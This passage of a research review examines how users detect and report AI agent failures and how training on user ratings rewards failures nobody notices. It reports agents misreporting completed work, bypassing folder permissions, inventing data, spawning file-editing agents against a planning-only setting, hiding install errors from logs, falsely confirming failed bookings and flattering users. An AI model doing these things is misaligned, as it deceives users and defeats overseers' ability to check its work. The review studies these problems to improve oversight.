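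In this study, neither programming experience nor skill in Python predicted how well people did, which conflicts with the result from *Looks Fine to Me*. The results may differ because skilled programmers are better at inventing and running tests than at judging a line of code by reading it. The difference could also be due to chance, since the trend among the 36 programmers was not strong. The assertions came from models as old as GPT-3.5, and current models probably write fewer incorrect ones. People would then encounter incorrect assertions less often, but their ability to recognise them might not change.

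### Checking an agent that uses the web

Most people who use agents are not programmers and cannot run a test on the result. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied people checking a Microsoft agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. All the participants worked at a large technology company and already knew something about agents.

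In their first experiment, 12 people asked the agent how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. In six cases the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Three of those six people noticed, but none of them got the correct answer. Another person, who was ordering a pizza, let the agent add two side dishes. The agent recorded in its log that it had put three items in the cart, and the person believed the log even though the cart, visible in the browser, held only two. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* similarly trusted a faulty instrument when a correct one was within reach.

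In a later experiment, 12 other people judged answers that the agent had already produced, half of which were wrong. They used either the ordinary display of the agent's steps or a new one that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They judged 73% of the answers correctly with the ordinary display and 77% with the new one. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so accuracy improved only because they rejected fewer correct answers.

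The new display did change how confident people were when they accepted wrong answers. With the ordinary display, their confidence averaged 3.6 on a seven-point scale when they accepted a wrong answer and 5.1 when they accepted a correct one. With the new display, the averages were 4.8 and 4.7. Low confidence can therefore be a useful warning in some conditions, and a well-meant change to the display can remove it. The sample is small, with 11 missed errors for each display.

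In an earlier round of the same research, people who accepted wrong answers often said the agent had approached the task sensibly. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable." A sound plan is weak evidence of a correct answer, because an agent can visit the right website and still copy the wrong number.

### Stopping an agent without knowing what is wrong

Users sometimes prevent a failure that they have not identified. The experiment in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) used websites with manipulative designs, such as a pre-ticked box for consenting to share personal data. Each of the 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's web agent, Operator, on eight others by watching a recording. They could approve the agent's actions by letting the recording run, or object by skipping the task.

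People noticed slightly less when supervising the agent. They reported seeing nothing manipulative in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Several said they had looked only at what the agent was clicking on. Even so, people avoided ten of the 16 manipulative designs more often when supervising, four equally often and two less often. Many had stopped the agent when it did something they did not expect, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them.

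Operator deserves some of the credit, since the researchers had chosen it because it was the best of six agents at avoiding these designs and often asked before taking a sensitive step. But the supervisors' caution counts as oversight too. A person can prevent a failure without an accurate mental model of it if the agent does something odd first and she can still stop it. She would have trouble reporting the failure afterwards, though. She could truthfully report that the agent skipped the terms and conditions, but the developer wouldn't learn from this that a box was already ticked.

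Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, had 48 people supervise agents on live websites under four arrangements. Plan-based arrangements reduced the number of problematic actions the agents took, but did less to help people correct such an action once it had appeared on the screen. Interviews suggested that people stepped in when they could see that their judgment was needed, and that having the right controls was not enough. The captain of the MD-88 also had the right controls but no clear cue to use them.

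### Which cockpit findings carry over

These experiments directly support some of the findings from cockpits. The argument for applying the others to AI agents still depends on the similarity between an agent and an autopilot.

| Finding from cockpits | Standing for users of AI agents |
|---|---|
| People often miss unusual failures that give no clear warning | Supported by several experiments, with both planted and natural errors |
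| People are often unaware of what they have missed | Supported, though their confidence sometimes falls when they are wrong |
| People can look at evidence of a failure without understanding it | Supported, but apparently less common when the evidence is a plainly wrong result |
| Long experience with the machine gives little protection | Tentative, from one small study |
| People find missing actions harder to notice than unwanted ones | Unresolved |
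| People mistake one mode for another | Mostly analogy |
| People forget limits that they seldom meet | Analogy |

Pilots missed about 80% of the planted problems in the cockpit experiments, and people missed roughly half in the agent experiments, but these rates are not comparable because the tasks differed. The pilots had to notice a problem while flying. Most of the people checking an agent had a finished result in front of them, time to examine it and, in several of the experiments, a direct question about whether it was correct, which few users get at work. The lower miss rate therefore doesn't show that programmers are more vigilant than pilots.

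Mode confusion is still mostly an analogy here, because these experiments measured only whether people found an error placed in the agent's output. Sarter and Woods had asked pilots what the automation would do, but these researchers did not ask people beforehand what the agent would do. A comparable test would give people an agent that edits files in some folders and only drafts changes in others. Researchers would ask them before each job what the agent was going to do, then check whether those who predicted wrongly were the ones who failed to notice that a file had not been edited. Incidents such as Kiro's show that agents have hidden settings that could confuse people. How often they do, and how many failures users miss as a result, is unknown.

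## Which failures do users of AI agents report, and which go unreported?

The experiments in the previous section tested people on failures that researchers had chosen. To learn what users complain about unprompted, Mittal and colleagues collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities that discuss AI models and agents, many of them devoted to coding. About 83,000 people wrote the posts between January 2025 and June 2026. The researchers looked for cases where an agent did a task in a way its user did not expect, such as changing files outside the task or reporting work it had not done. They excluded complaints that an agent was not good enough at a task.

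The researchers drew up a list of failures from 120 posts, then had an AI model search thousands more for kinds they had missed. Using the final list of 23 kinds, the model found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts. In a check against human labels on 95 posts, about 95% of the model's labels were correct, but it found only about two thirds of the failures the humans had marked. The posts therefore probably contain more failures than the model counted.

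The most common complaint, at 15.4% of the failures, was that an agent kept running without getting anywhere. One user counted 64 apologies from an agent and 294 attempts to stop itself. The next most common complaints were that agents ignored an explicit instruction (13.0%), departed from the expected plan (11.5%) or misreported what they had done (10.3%). Misreporting is the fault in the fifteen-file job. The model found 679 examples of misreporting, so users do sometimes check an agent's account of its work and find it false.

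These counts are a poor measure of how often agents fail. A post in the ClaudeAI community was nearly four times as likely to describe a failure as one in LocalLLaMA, where people discuss models they run on their own computers. That may only be because the two communities like to talk about different things.

Trends in complaints are also hard to interpret. Over the 18 months, the share of reported failures in which an agent ignored instructions or strayed from a plan fell from about 31% to 21%. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 recorded coding sessions rather than complaints, and found that problems became less common overall, but that violations of users' constraints and inaccurate reports by agents made up a growing share of them. The two studies group failures differently, so they may not conflict. But a developer who followed only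 the complaints might conclude that failing to follow instructions was becoming a smaller part of the problem.

### Remembering a failure and recognising one

Mittal and colleagues then surveyed 73 experienced users, first asking whether anything had gone wrong when an agent did a task for them. Only 36 described a specific failure of a kind the researchers were studying, and their answers covered 14 of the 23 kinds. Each participant then read descriptions and short scenarios of five kinds and said which they had experienced, and every kind had happened to at least one person.

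Because the opening question asked about only one occasion, some of the gap between 14 kinds and 23 could arise without any forgetting. If 36 people each described one failure, and all 23 kinds were equally likely, they would cover about 18 kinds on average. The responses about flattery are better evidence of forgetting. Thirteen of the 16 people who read about agents that flatter or apologise too much had experienced this, yet none of the 73 had mentioned it unprompted.

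Complaints on Reddit were no better a guide to what the participants had experienced.

| What the agent does | Share of failures on Reddit | Participants who had experienced it |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps running without making progress | 15.4% | 11 of 17 |
| Sounds more certain than it should | 3.6% | 13 of 17 |
| Exposes private information | 2.5% | 1 of 14 |
| Passes a check without doing the real job | 1.9% | 4 of 17 |
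| Gives in to the user when the user is wrong | 1.4% | 15 of 17 |
| Flatters or apologises too much | 1.3% | 13 of 16 |
| Bypasses a security control | 1.3% | 5 of 17 |

Reddit users described leaks of private information nearly twice as often as flattery, although far fewer survey participants had experienced a leak. Across all 23 kinds of failure, the share of participants who had experienced each one had almost no correlation with how often it came up on Reddit (0.03) or in the unprompted answers (−0.06). With only 23 kinds to compare, there could still be a moderate correlation. The measures also count different things, because someone whose agent stalls every day may post about it many times but counts only once in the survey. Still, the contrast between leaks and flattery suggests that people post about what alarms or frustrates them, not just what they encounter most often.

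Users can easily describe flattery. Four of the 16 people Sharma and colleagues interviewed complained that a chatbot told them what they wanted to hear, but they said so because a researcher had asked. Users who aren't asked may not think of flattery as a fault, or may enjoy it, although it was serious enough for OpenAI to withdraw its April 2025 update.

### Are the worst failures the hardest to notice?

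Participants also rated each failure from 1 to 5 for how serious it was and how easy it was to notice. Mittal and colleagues averaged these ratings for each of the 23 kinds of failure and found a rank correlation of −0.61 between seriousness and ease of noticing, where −1 would mean that one ranking reverses the other and 0 that they are unrelated. The kinds that people considered more serious therefore tended to be the ones they considered harder to notice, though there were many exceptions.

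Bypassing a security control had an average severity of 4.24. In one scenario, an agent is allowed to change files in only one folder, and suggests editing a settings file elsewhere. The user tells it to propose the change instead. The agent agrees, then gives itself access in the background and overwrites the file. The user notices only because of git, a program that tracks changes to files.

Users can see flattery when it happens. In one scenario, a user remarks that a conversation feels unfocused, and the agent replies with a long apology and thanks the user for being so direct. The failure is in the reply she reads, even if she doesn't think of it as a failure.

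There are at least two reasons to expect a negative correlation even if serious failures are not naturally better hidden. First, a failure nobody finds can do damage for longer, so people may call it serious partly because it is hard to notice. Second, the ratings depend on who gave them. Participants who had experienced a failure found it easier to notice and rated it about 0.6 points less serious than those who merely found it plausible. Most people who rated flattery had experienced it, while most who rated security bypasses had not. But this would lower the severity of flattery relative to security bypasses by only about 0.3 points. The average severity ratings for security bypasses and for the mildest kind of failure, in which an agent misstates what tools it has, were 2.4 points apart.

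The sample is also small. Between 14 and 17 people rated each kind of failure. Five of 17 had experienced a security bypass, which is consistent with a true share between about 13% and 53%. If the 23 kinds were a random sample of all kinds of failure, the correlation could plausibly lie between about −0.8 and −0.25.

The main problem is that nobody measured how noticeable these failures were, and a larger sample would not solve it. Participants gave their own opinion, and the programmers in the previous section were confident about most of the defects they missed. Participants could also report only the failures they had noticed, like the pilots who described automation surprises. The survey therefore cannot show whether the low figures for security bypasses and leaks mean that these failures are rare or well hidden. The −0.61 is good evidence that experienced users expect to have most trouble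 noticing the failures they fear most, but weaker evidence that they actually do.

### Conversations that end without a complaint

Recorded conversations show how users respond to failures without relying on what users remember. They can reveal unsignalled failures, in which the user gives no recorded sign of a problem, whether or not they noticed it. In the ChatGPT conversations that Potts and Sudhof studied, 79% of failures were unsignalled. Users reacted to another 12%, for example by correcting the answer, and in the remaining 9% they reacted to some problems but not others. In conversations with more than one user message, 50% of failures were unsignalled, compared with 54.7% in the first version of the study, which put the overall figure at 78%.

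The published percentages show how much of this silence comes from people who sent only one message and so had no chance to object. Let m be the share of all failures that came from longer conversations, and u the share of failures in one-message conversations that were unsignalled:

0.79 = 0.50m + u(1 − m)

Since u cannot exceed 1, m can be at most 0.42. Unsignalled failures in longer conversations were then at most 0.50 × 0.42 = 21% of all failures, or 27% of the unsignalled ones. The other 73% or more came from people who sent a single message. Potts and Sudhof's own figures therefore imply that single-message conversations account for most unsignalled failures, although Potts and Sudhof deny this. The 50% rate for longer conversations is a better measure of how often people stay silent when they could have objected.

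Three AI models first tagged each conversation with signals, such as a factual error by the chatbot or a correction by the user. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then read a summary of these tags, but not the conversation itself, and labeled whether there had been a failure and whether the user had reacted. When OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did the same job, 94% of its labels matched Claude's. This shows that the method is consistent, but the labels can match even when the summary is wrong, because both models read the same one.

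The models were better at recognising users' reactions than failures. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.70 for whether the user had corrected the chatbot and 0.49 for whether the chatbot had made a factual error. Mistaking good answers for failures would tend to inflate the share of failures that went unsignalled, because users seldom complain about good answers. The effect would probably be modest. If a fifth of the supposed failures were acceptable answers that nobody had complained about, the unsignalled share would fall from 79% to 74%.

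Even if every label were correct, a user's silence would not show that they were unaware of a failure, because the labelling model was told to put failures the user "did not catch" in the same category as failures the user did not react to. In the most common pattern, which Potts and Sudhof call "the walkaway", the conversation ends with the user's need unmet and no complaint.

The conversations are also old and come from an unusual setting. Most were with GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and users got free access in return for letting researchers publish what they wrote. They were using a chatbot rather than giving an agent a long task. Both authors work with Bigspin AI and recommend their categories of failure for monitoring AI products, so the company may benefit from the finding that complaints miss most failures. They have published their data and code, so others can check the result.

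Users of coding agents may object more readily. In the ChatGPT conversations, the link with visible reactions was strongest in software development, where many users are experts and can test what they get. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of coding-agent sessions, classified each session by how the user behaved. In the most common type, the user was an "expert nitpicker", who keeps a steady goal and meticulously corrects the agent's output. This type was also the most common among "vibe coding" sessions, where people leave the coding to the agent, and made up 37% of them. Users who make many corrections can still miss a silent failure.

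### Failures that users found before the developer did

Developers also miss failures that users notice. One product team spent months looking for gender and racial bias in a system that captions images. After release, users told the team it was labelling mosques and synagogues as churches. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) describes this example and collects 15 cases in which people discovered or investigated harmful behaviour while using a system.

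The best-known case concerns the algorithm Twitter used to crop pictures for previews. Twitter had tested it for bias before introducing it. In September 2020 a user posted a wide picture of himself beside a Black colleague, and the preview showed only the user, who had lighter skin. When he flipped the picture, the preview still showed only him. Another user put the politicians Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends of a long picture, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was at. Someone suggested that the algorithm was selecting McConnell's red tie over Obama's blue one, so users swapped the ties, but the preview still showed McConnell. After the press covered the story, Twitter said it would rely less on the algorithm and give users more control.

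These people did not need to know how the algorithm worked. They could see the failure, anyone could repeat the test, and thousands of them could compare results and rule out other explanations. Later research has also found users effective in this role. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) describes behavioural studies of how users find harms that expert-led audits miss. *WeAudit* (2025) presents a system in which users compare generative AI outputs, discuss what they find and file structured reports.

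Whether a complaint attracts attention depends on much more than whether it is right. In January 2019, more than a year before the case about race, a researcher noticed that the same Twitter algorithm had cropped out the heads of two women in a picture but not those of two men. Few other people complained, and the complaint had little effect.

Two cases involving online ratings show that a complaint with better evidence can get less publicity. Guests on Booking.com who gave a hotel the lowest mark in every category found that the site still gave it 2.5 out of 10. They demonstrated the fault by trying different combinations of marks, but it got little publicity, though Booking.com eventually lowered the minimum to 1. Business owners on Yelp claimed that the site hid their good reviews after they declined to buy advertising. Their complaint was widely publicised and led to lawsuits, which courts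 dismissed for lack of scientific evidence. Shen and colleagues suggest that the Yelp users attracted more attention because their livelihoods were at stake and they had a forum where they could organise. Booking.com gave guests no way to talk to each other.

Shen and colleagues found their cases by searching news and social media, so their collection contains only publicised failures. The cases show that users can find failures developers miss, but not how often they do. Users of agents also lack some of the advantages of the people who tested Twitter. An agent may have worked on private files that strangers can't inspect, and it may behave differently if it runs the same job again.

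### What users' public posts reveal about agents

Many users of agents still publish evidence. For *Scheming in the wild* (2026), Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London research organisation, searched X for posts in which people shared a screenshot of an AI system behaving badly or a link to the conversation. They looked for scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what users or developers want, and for related behaviour such as disobeying an instruction or hiding an action.

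The search returned about 3.4 million posts from October 2025 to March 2026. One AI model reduced these to 183,420, and another scored each of those from 0 to 9 for the strength of its evidence. Removing duplicates left 698 incidents with a score of at least 5. In one, Claude wrote itself a message approving the release of a website, acted on it, and then told the user that the user had written it. In another, a user had put Gemini in a planning-only mode, but it reportedly started a second agent with permission to change files. The AI Incident Database, which relies heavily on news reports, held only a small fraction of these incidents.

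Public posts can also lead to repairs. An incident involving Replit's coding agent first appeared on X, and the attention forced the company to update the agent.

The weaknesses of this evidence are much like those of the Reddit posts. Three quarters of the incidents had the minimum score of 5, which the researchers used for clear but partial evidence, minor behaviour or posts of uncertain credibility. Some may be ordinary mistakes that look like disobedience. The number of incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, while the number of posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7 times. But the count depends on several things at once:

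reported incidents = uses of agents × incidents per use × chance that a user posts evidence

Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that the rise could be explained by more use, a change in reporting, or a change in how agents behave. They also expect heavy under-reporting, because professionals may be unable to share confidential work and less technical users may not realise that what they saw was unusual.

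The researchers found no clear case in the posts of unfaithful reasoning, in which the reasoning a model writes out differs from the process that produced its answer. They suggest it may be too subtle for users to notice. If so, users would not report it even if it happened every day.

Users described what an agent had done more reliably than they explained why it had done it. One user caught a coding agent inventing data to make a repair look successful, and the agent replied that it did this "so you'd stop being angry". The invented data are good evidence that the agent failed, but its explanation is weak evidence of the cause, because it could have made that up too.

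### Where each kind of failure leaves the reporting chain

Even experts can misdescribe a failure they have seen clearly. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026) examines 30 publicly reported incidents in which people lost control of a coding agent. Most were experienced developers with access to logs, and often to the agent's source code. They still could not tell a rule the software enforced from an instruction the model tended to follow.

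Suppose the programmer tells her agent never to publish code without asking, and it publishes some anyway. She may report that a safeguard broke, although nothing enforced the instruction she wrote in her request. A developer who believes her will search the permission system and find nothing wrong. The captain of flight 043 made a similar error when he blamed a system he knew for the actions of one he had never heard of.

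In the table, "well" means the evidence contains many recognisable reports, not that users report most cases. No study measures the whole chain for any of these kinds of failure, so the step in the last column is a judgement based on the evidence above.

| Kind of failure | How well users report it | Step that matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Agent stalls or wastes money | Well | Trace: the user can watch the time and cost |
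| Agent deletes the user's own data | Well | Notice: the loss gets in the way of the user's work |
| Agent disobeys a plain instruction | Well, if the result is on view | Describe: the user can quote the instruction |
| Output is biased in a way others can reproduce | Well, if enough people join in | Describe: repeated tests show what triggers it |
| Agent claims work it has not done | Unevenly | Notice: the user has to check the claim |
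| Agent bypasses a control or leaks data elsewhere | Badly | Trace: the user may see no sign of it |
| Agent ignores a rule that nothing enforces | Often, but inaccurately | Attribute and describe: the user may blame a safeguard that never existed |
| Agent flatters or gives in to the user | Badly | Submit: the user sees it but has little reason to complain |
| Agent fails on confidential work | Badly in public | Submit: the user may not be free to share the evidence |

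A failure can also move from one row to another as its effects emerge. In one of the incidents on X, Claude Opus 4.6 told a user that it had saved some files to disk, when it had kept them only in its working memory. The user asked twice whether the files were saved, and it said yes both times. The user had no loss to report until the system condensed that memory to make room and the files disappeared. If the user hadn't needed the files until months later, they might never have posted about the failure, or might have blamed the disk.

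## What happens when an AI system is trained on its users' ratings?

If the user whose files disappeared had first given Claude's false assurance a thumbs up, a developer training on that rating would have rewarded the false assurance.

Ratings affect an AI model through reinforcement learning. The developer gives the model a prompt, assigns each of its responses a score, called the reward, and adjusts the model so that higher-scoring responses become more likely. Users rate only a few responses, so developers usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict how people would rate the rest. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta did this with the heart that people can attach to a chatbot's message. About one message in a thousand gets a heart. Meta trained a reward model on a million examples to estimate a message's chance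 of getting one, then trained the chatbot to write messages with higher estimates. The general method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), also uses judgments from paid evaluators.

When an AI system is trained on its users' ratings, its reward depends on what users believe about the work, so a failure that nobody notices scores as well as a success.

### When a false claim pays

An invented example shows how training on users' ratings favours false claims. Two agents each succeed on 70% of their tasks. The candid agent admits its failures, while the bluffing agent always claims success. Users score a task 1 if they believe it is finished and 0 if they don't. They catch 40% of the false claims, about the share of silent defects that the programmers fixed in *Looks Fine to Me*.

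candid agent's average = 0.70 × 1 + 0.30 × 0 = 0.70

bluffing agent's average = 0.70 × 1 + 0.30 × 0.60 × 1 = 0.88

The agents are equally good at the work, but training on these scores would favour bluffing.

The developer could respond by deducting a penalty, c, whenever a user catches a false claim. If users catch a share q of them, the bluffing agent's average score on a failed task is:

(1 − q) × 1 − q × c

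The candid agent scores 0 on a failed task, so bluffing loses its advantage when this expression falls below zero, which happens when:

c > (1 − q)/q

The 70% success rate doesn't affect the comparison, because both agents score the same on the tasks they complete. The penalty has to exceed 1.5 if users catch 40% of false claims, and 19 if they catch 5%.

A penalty that large also falls on good work that users reject by mistake. If users also wrongly reject 5% of good work, and the developer deducts 19 points each time, a completed task scores 0.95 − 0.05 × 19 = 0 on average. An agent would then score just as well by reporting that it could not do the task, without trying. The developer also needs an independent record to estimate q.

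Rewarding agents for admitting failures is no easier than penalizing them for hiding failures. Without a penalty, the developer would have to give an admitted failure a score of 1 − q to remove the advantage of hiding it. At a 5% catch rate that is 0.95, nearly as much as for doing the job. Users may instead mark an agent down for admitting a failure. If they take off 0.5 points, the penalty needed at a 40% catch rate rises from 1.5 to 2.75.

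### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a more general theory of this problem. Its evaluator sees only part of what happened, such as a log, and forms a belief about the rest, whereas earlier analyses of RLHF assumed that the evaluator could see everything. She tends to prefer whichever run she expects was more valuable, so training on her choices produces an agent whose runs look as good as possible to her, whether or not they are actually good.

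The evaluator may think a run was better than it was, or worse. Averaged over many runs:

apparent performance = true performance + overestimation − underestimation

Lang and colleagues define two types of failure by comparing the trained agent with another agent, here one that truly performs best:

- **Deceptive inflation** means that the evaluator overestimates the trained agent more, and its apparent performance is higher.
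- **Overjustification** means that the evaluator underestimates the trained agent less, but its true performance is lower.

They prove that at least one of these must occur whenever the agent that looks best is not among those that perform best, and the best performer is not among those that look best. This follows from the equation above, because apparent performance can rise while true performance falls only if overestimation increases or underestimation decreases. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the evaluator.

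In one example of deceptive inflation, an agent has to install CUDA, a software package for graphics chips. If the installation fails, the agent can discard the error message before it reaches the log. An evaluator who sees no mention of CUDA in the log can't tell whether the agent skipped the step or tried, failed and hid the error. If she thinks hiding is unlikely, she will prefer this log to one that shows an error, and training will teach the agent to hide its errors.

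More suspicion does not always help. In another example, the agent installs a package and no message appears if the installation succeeds. The agent can also produce a long log proving that the installation worked, but the user would rather not read it. If the evaluator doubts that silence means success, training will teach the agent to produce the log. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification and compare it to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting on last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next step.

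An evaluator who reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the agent behaved would give correct feedback even without seeing its work. A good enough mental model can therefore compensate for seeing little of the work. This is little help to users of a novel agent, because they have had no chance to form such a model.

Developers could also adjust training to account for what the evaluator cannot see. Lang and colleagues tried this in four versions of the installation examples. Ordinary training never found the best behaviour, while the adjusted training found it in three versions, once by luck. In the fourth, the agent continued to hide errors. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent was set to hide errors, so the feedback could not show how much the evaluator disliked hiding them.

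The adjustment also requires knowing what the evaluator believes, which Rushby had to guess when he modelled pilots. A developer would have to make many such guesses for thousands of users who hold different beliefs about an agent.

### Models that became more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues also tested the problem on people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They compared models before and after training, using two tasks. In one, 35 people recruited through the freelance site Upwork had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage, along with its argument for it. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to judge a model's program and could run their own tests on it. The participants earned more for correct judgments and did not know which version of the model they were judging.

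The researchers used three rewards. For the questions, one reward model imitated people's judgments of similar arguments, and another predicted the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the responses of two models. For the programs, the model received a reward when its program passed two simple tests, because students in a pilot study had relied on two or three simple tests of their own.

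People approved of the trained models' work more often, although it was hardly more likely to be correct. They also accepted more wrong answers and programs. The last column shows c, calculated from the formula with q as the share of wrong outputs that people rejected.

| Reward used in training | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after training | Penalty needed, before and after |
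|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% | 0.7 → 1.9 |
| Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% | 0.9 → 2.4 |
| Two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% | 0.4 → 0.9 |

The catch rate was fixed in the two-agent example, but here training lowered it, so a penalty that was large enough at the start would have been too small by the end.

The trained models made their wrong answers more persuasive by inventing better evidence, picking out favourable passages and contradicting themselves less. The programs they wrote became harder to read, so the students had to rely more on tests. Faulty programs often passed every test the students wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests and the original model's passed 58.3%, yet the trained model's program did better on the students' tests.

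The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become lazier. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often. The flaw was therefore in what the reward measured, not in reinforcement learning itself.

The models were small by 2026 standards, with seven billion parameters each, and the evaluators worked under a time limit. The programming result comes from only ten students. The experiment shows that ordinary training can make errors harder to catch, but can't show how much this happens in current products, whose developers use many other rewards.

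### An agent that hid a failed booking

Users can be easier to mislead than paid evaluators, because a model has more information about the person it is talking to. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by another AI model.

In one scenario, a simulated user asks an agent to book something such as a flight, and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. These users tended to give negative feedback when the agent mentioned the error, and over several rounds of training it stopped mentioning it. It learned instead to say that the booking had gone through, to cast doubt on the trip ("are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?"), or to ask for more details as if there had been no error. The false confirmation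 is deceptive inflation, since the agent looks better only because the user can't see the error.

In another scenario, users discussed personal problems with a chatbot. When only 2% of them would reward harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise these users and encourage them, while giving everyone else suitable advice. A developer who looked at average behaviour could easily miss this, and standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no difference from the original model.

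Williams and colleagues tried to prevent these behaviours in two ways. Adding ordinary safety examples did little, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Having another AI model remove harmful conversations from the data worked better in some scenarios. In the booking scenario, this filtering stopped the agent from lying about bookings, but the agent learned to talk users out of booking instead, which was harder for the filtering model to recognise as harmful.

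No real people took part, and the researchers chose scenarios in which they expected trouble. Still, the booking result is easier to believe than the one about vulnerable users, because it requires only a failure that nobody can see and users who, like most people, dislike bad news.

### When training increases agreement

Later work has made it clearer when ratings push a model in the wrong direction. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse what happens when a user states a false belief and the model can either agree or correct it. For light training, their result comes down to:

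change in agreement ≈ β × p(1 − p) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting)

β is the strength of the training, and p is the share of the original model's responses that agree with the false belief. If the reward model has learned from people's ratings to score agreement higher, training makes the model agree more often.

The effect of biased ratings also depends on how often the original model agrees with the user. If it agrees half the time, p(1 − p) is 0.25. If it agrees 1% of the time, p(1 − p) is about 0.01, so the same bias has roughly a twenty-fifth of the effect. With stronger training, a few agreeing responses with very high rewards can increase agreement even if corrections score higher on average.

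Shapira and colleagues found that reward models often favoured agreement, and that this changed the trained model's behaviour in every set-up they tried. They propose subtracting just enough reward from agreement to stop training from increasing it. This remedy suits sycophancy because a developer can collect false statements and see whether the model agrees with them. To apply it to an agent that falsely claims to have finished a job, the developer would first have to know that the job was unfinished.

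### The ChatGPT update that users liked and then complained about

This problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company thought the ratings had probably increased the sycophancy, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

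Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none specifically reported sycophancy, and the release process included no test for it. OpenAI chose its users' approval over its testers' unease and released the update.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that users complained the model had become fawning. One user wrote on OpenAI's forum, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, that it gave "absurd, unearned praise" and sometimes called people divine. OpenAI found that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse.

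By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before a conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

Users' ratings helped cause the fault that their complaints later helped expose. But training on the ratings was one of several changes to the model, and OpenAI was also watching internal signals and how people used the model. It has not published an experiment that separates these influences.

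Ratings and complaints probably disagreed because they measure different things. A thumbs up is a reaction to one answer, and flattery that pleases someone once may annoy them by the tenth time. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". An average rating can also hide a minority who strongly dislike a change, while a few angry posts can draw attention to it.

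The complaints worked because users could see the flattery and remembered the model without it. If the update had instead made the model falsely claim to have finished work, users would have noticed much less to complain about that weekend.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let volunteers try some updates early. It also said that problems such as deception and unreliability could now block a release even if trial users liked the model.

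### Thumbs up for harmful conversations

Flattery was noticeable, but people may also approve of a conversation without realising that it misled them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations that could disempower users by distorting their beliefs, value judgments or actions. For example, Claude might agree that a user is the target of a conspiracy, or write a confrontational message for the user to send to a partner. An AI model classified 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of false beliefs, occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, according to Anthropic.

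To find out how users felt about such conversations, the researchers classified more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distortion had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

Once users appeared to have acted against their own values or judgment, their conversations got fewer thumbs up than average. Some, for example, sent a message that Claude had drafted, then regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me". But users who had adopted false beliefs, and seemed to have acted on them, still rated their conversations more highly than average. Many probably saw nothing to regret, because they still held those beliefs.

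Some of this difference comes from how the researchers identified the cases. An expression of regret suggests that someone acted on bad advice, but also that they are unhappy with the conversation. "You've opened my eyes" suggests both a new belief and a satisfied user. The finding that risky conversations got higher ratings is more reliable because it doesn't depend on such remarks. However, it still comes from people who chose to give a rating, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful answer.

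### Do other rewards solve the problem?

Developers can reply that they do not train on ratings alone. OpenAI also scores responses for correctness, helpfulness, safety and agreement with its published rules. Sharma, McCain and colleagues say that training in 2026 has moved well beyond human feedback and that developers also use artificial examples based on written principles, but that human feedback still plays a central role.

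Their own study gives this reply some support. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write up to 32 responses to each of 360 artificial prompts, then chose the best using one of Anthropic's reward models, which was trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. Choosing this way did not change the share of disempowering responses much. The reward model's scores did not show the strong preference for such responses that users' ratings would suggest, but they didn't discourage them either.

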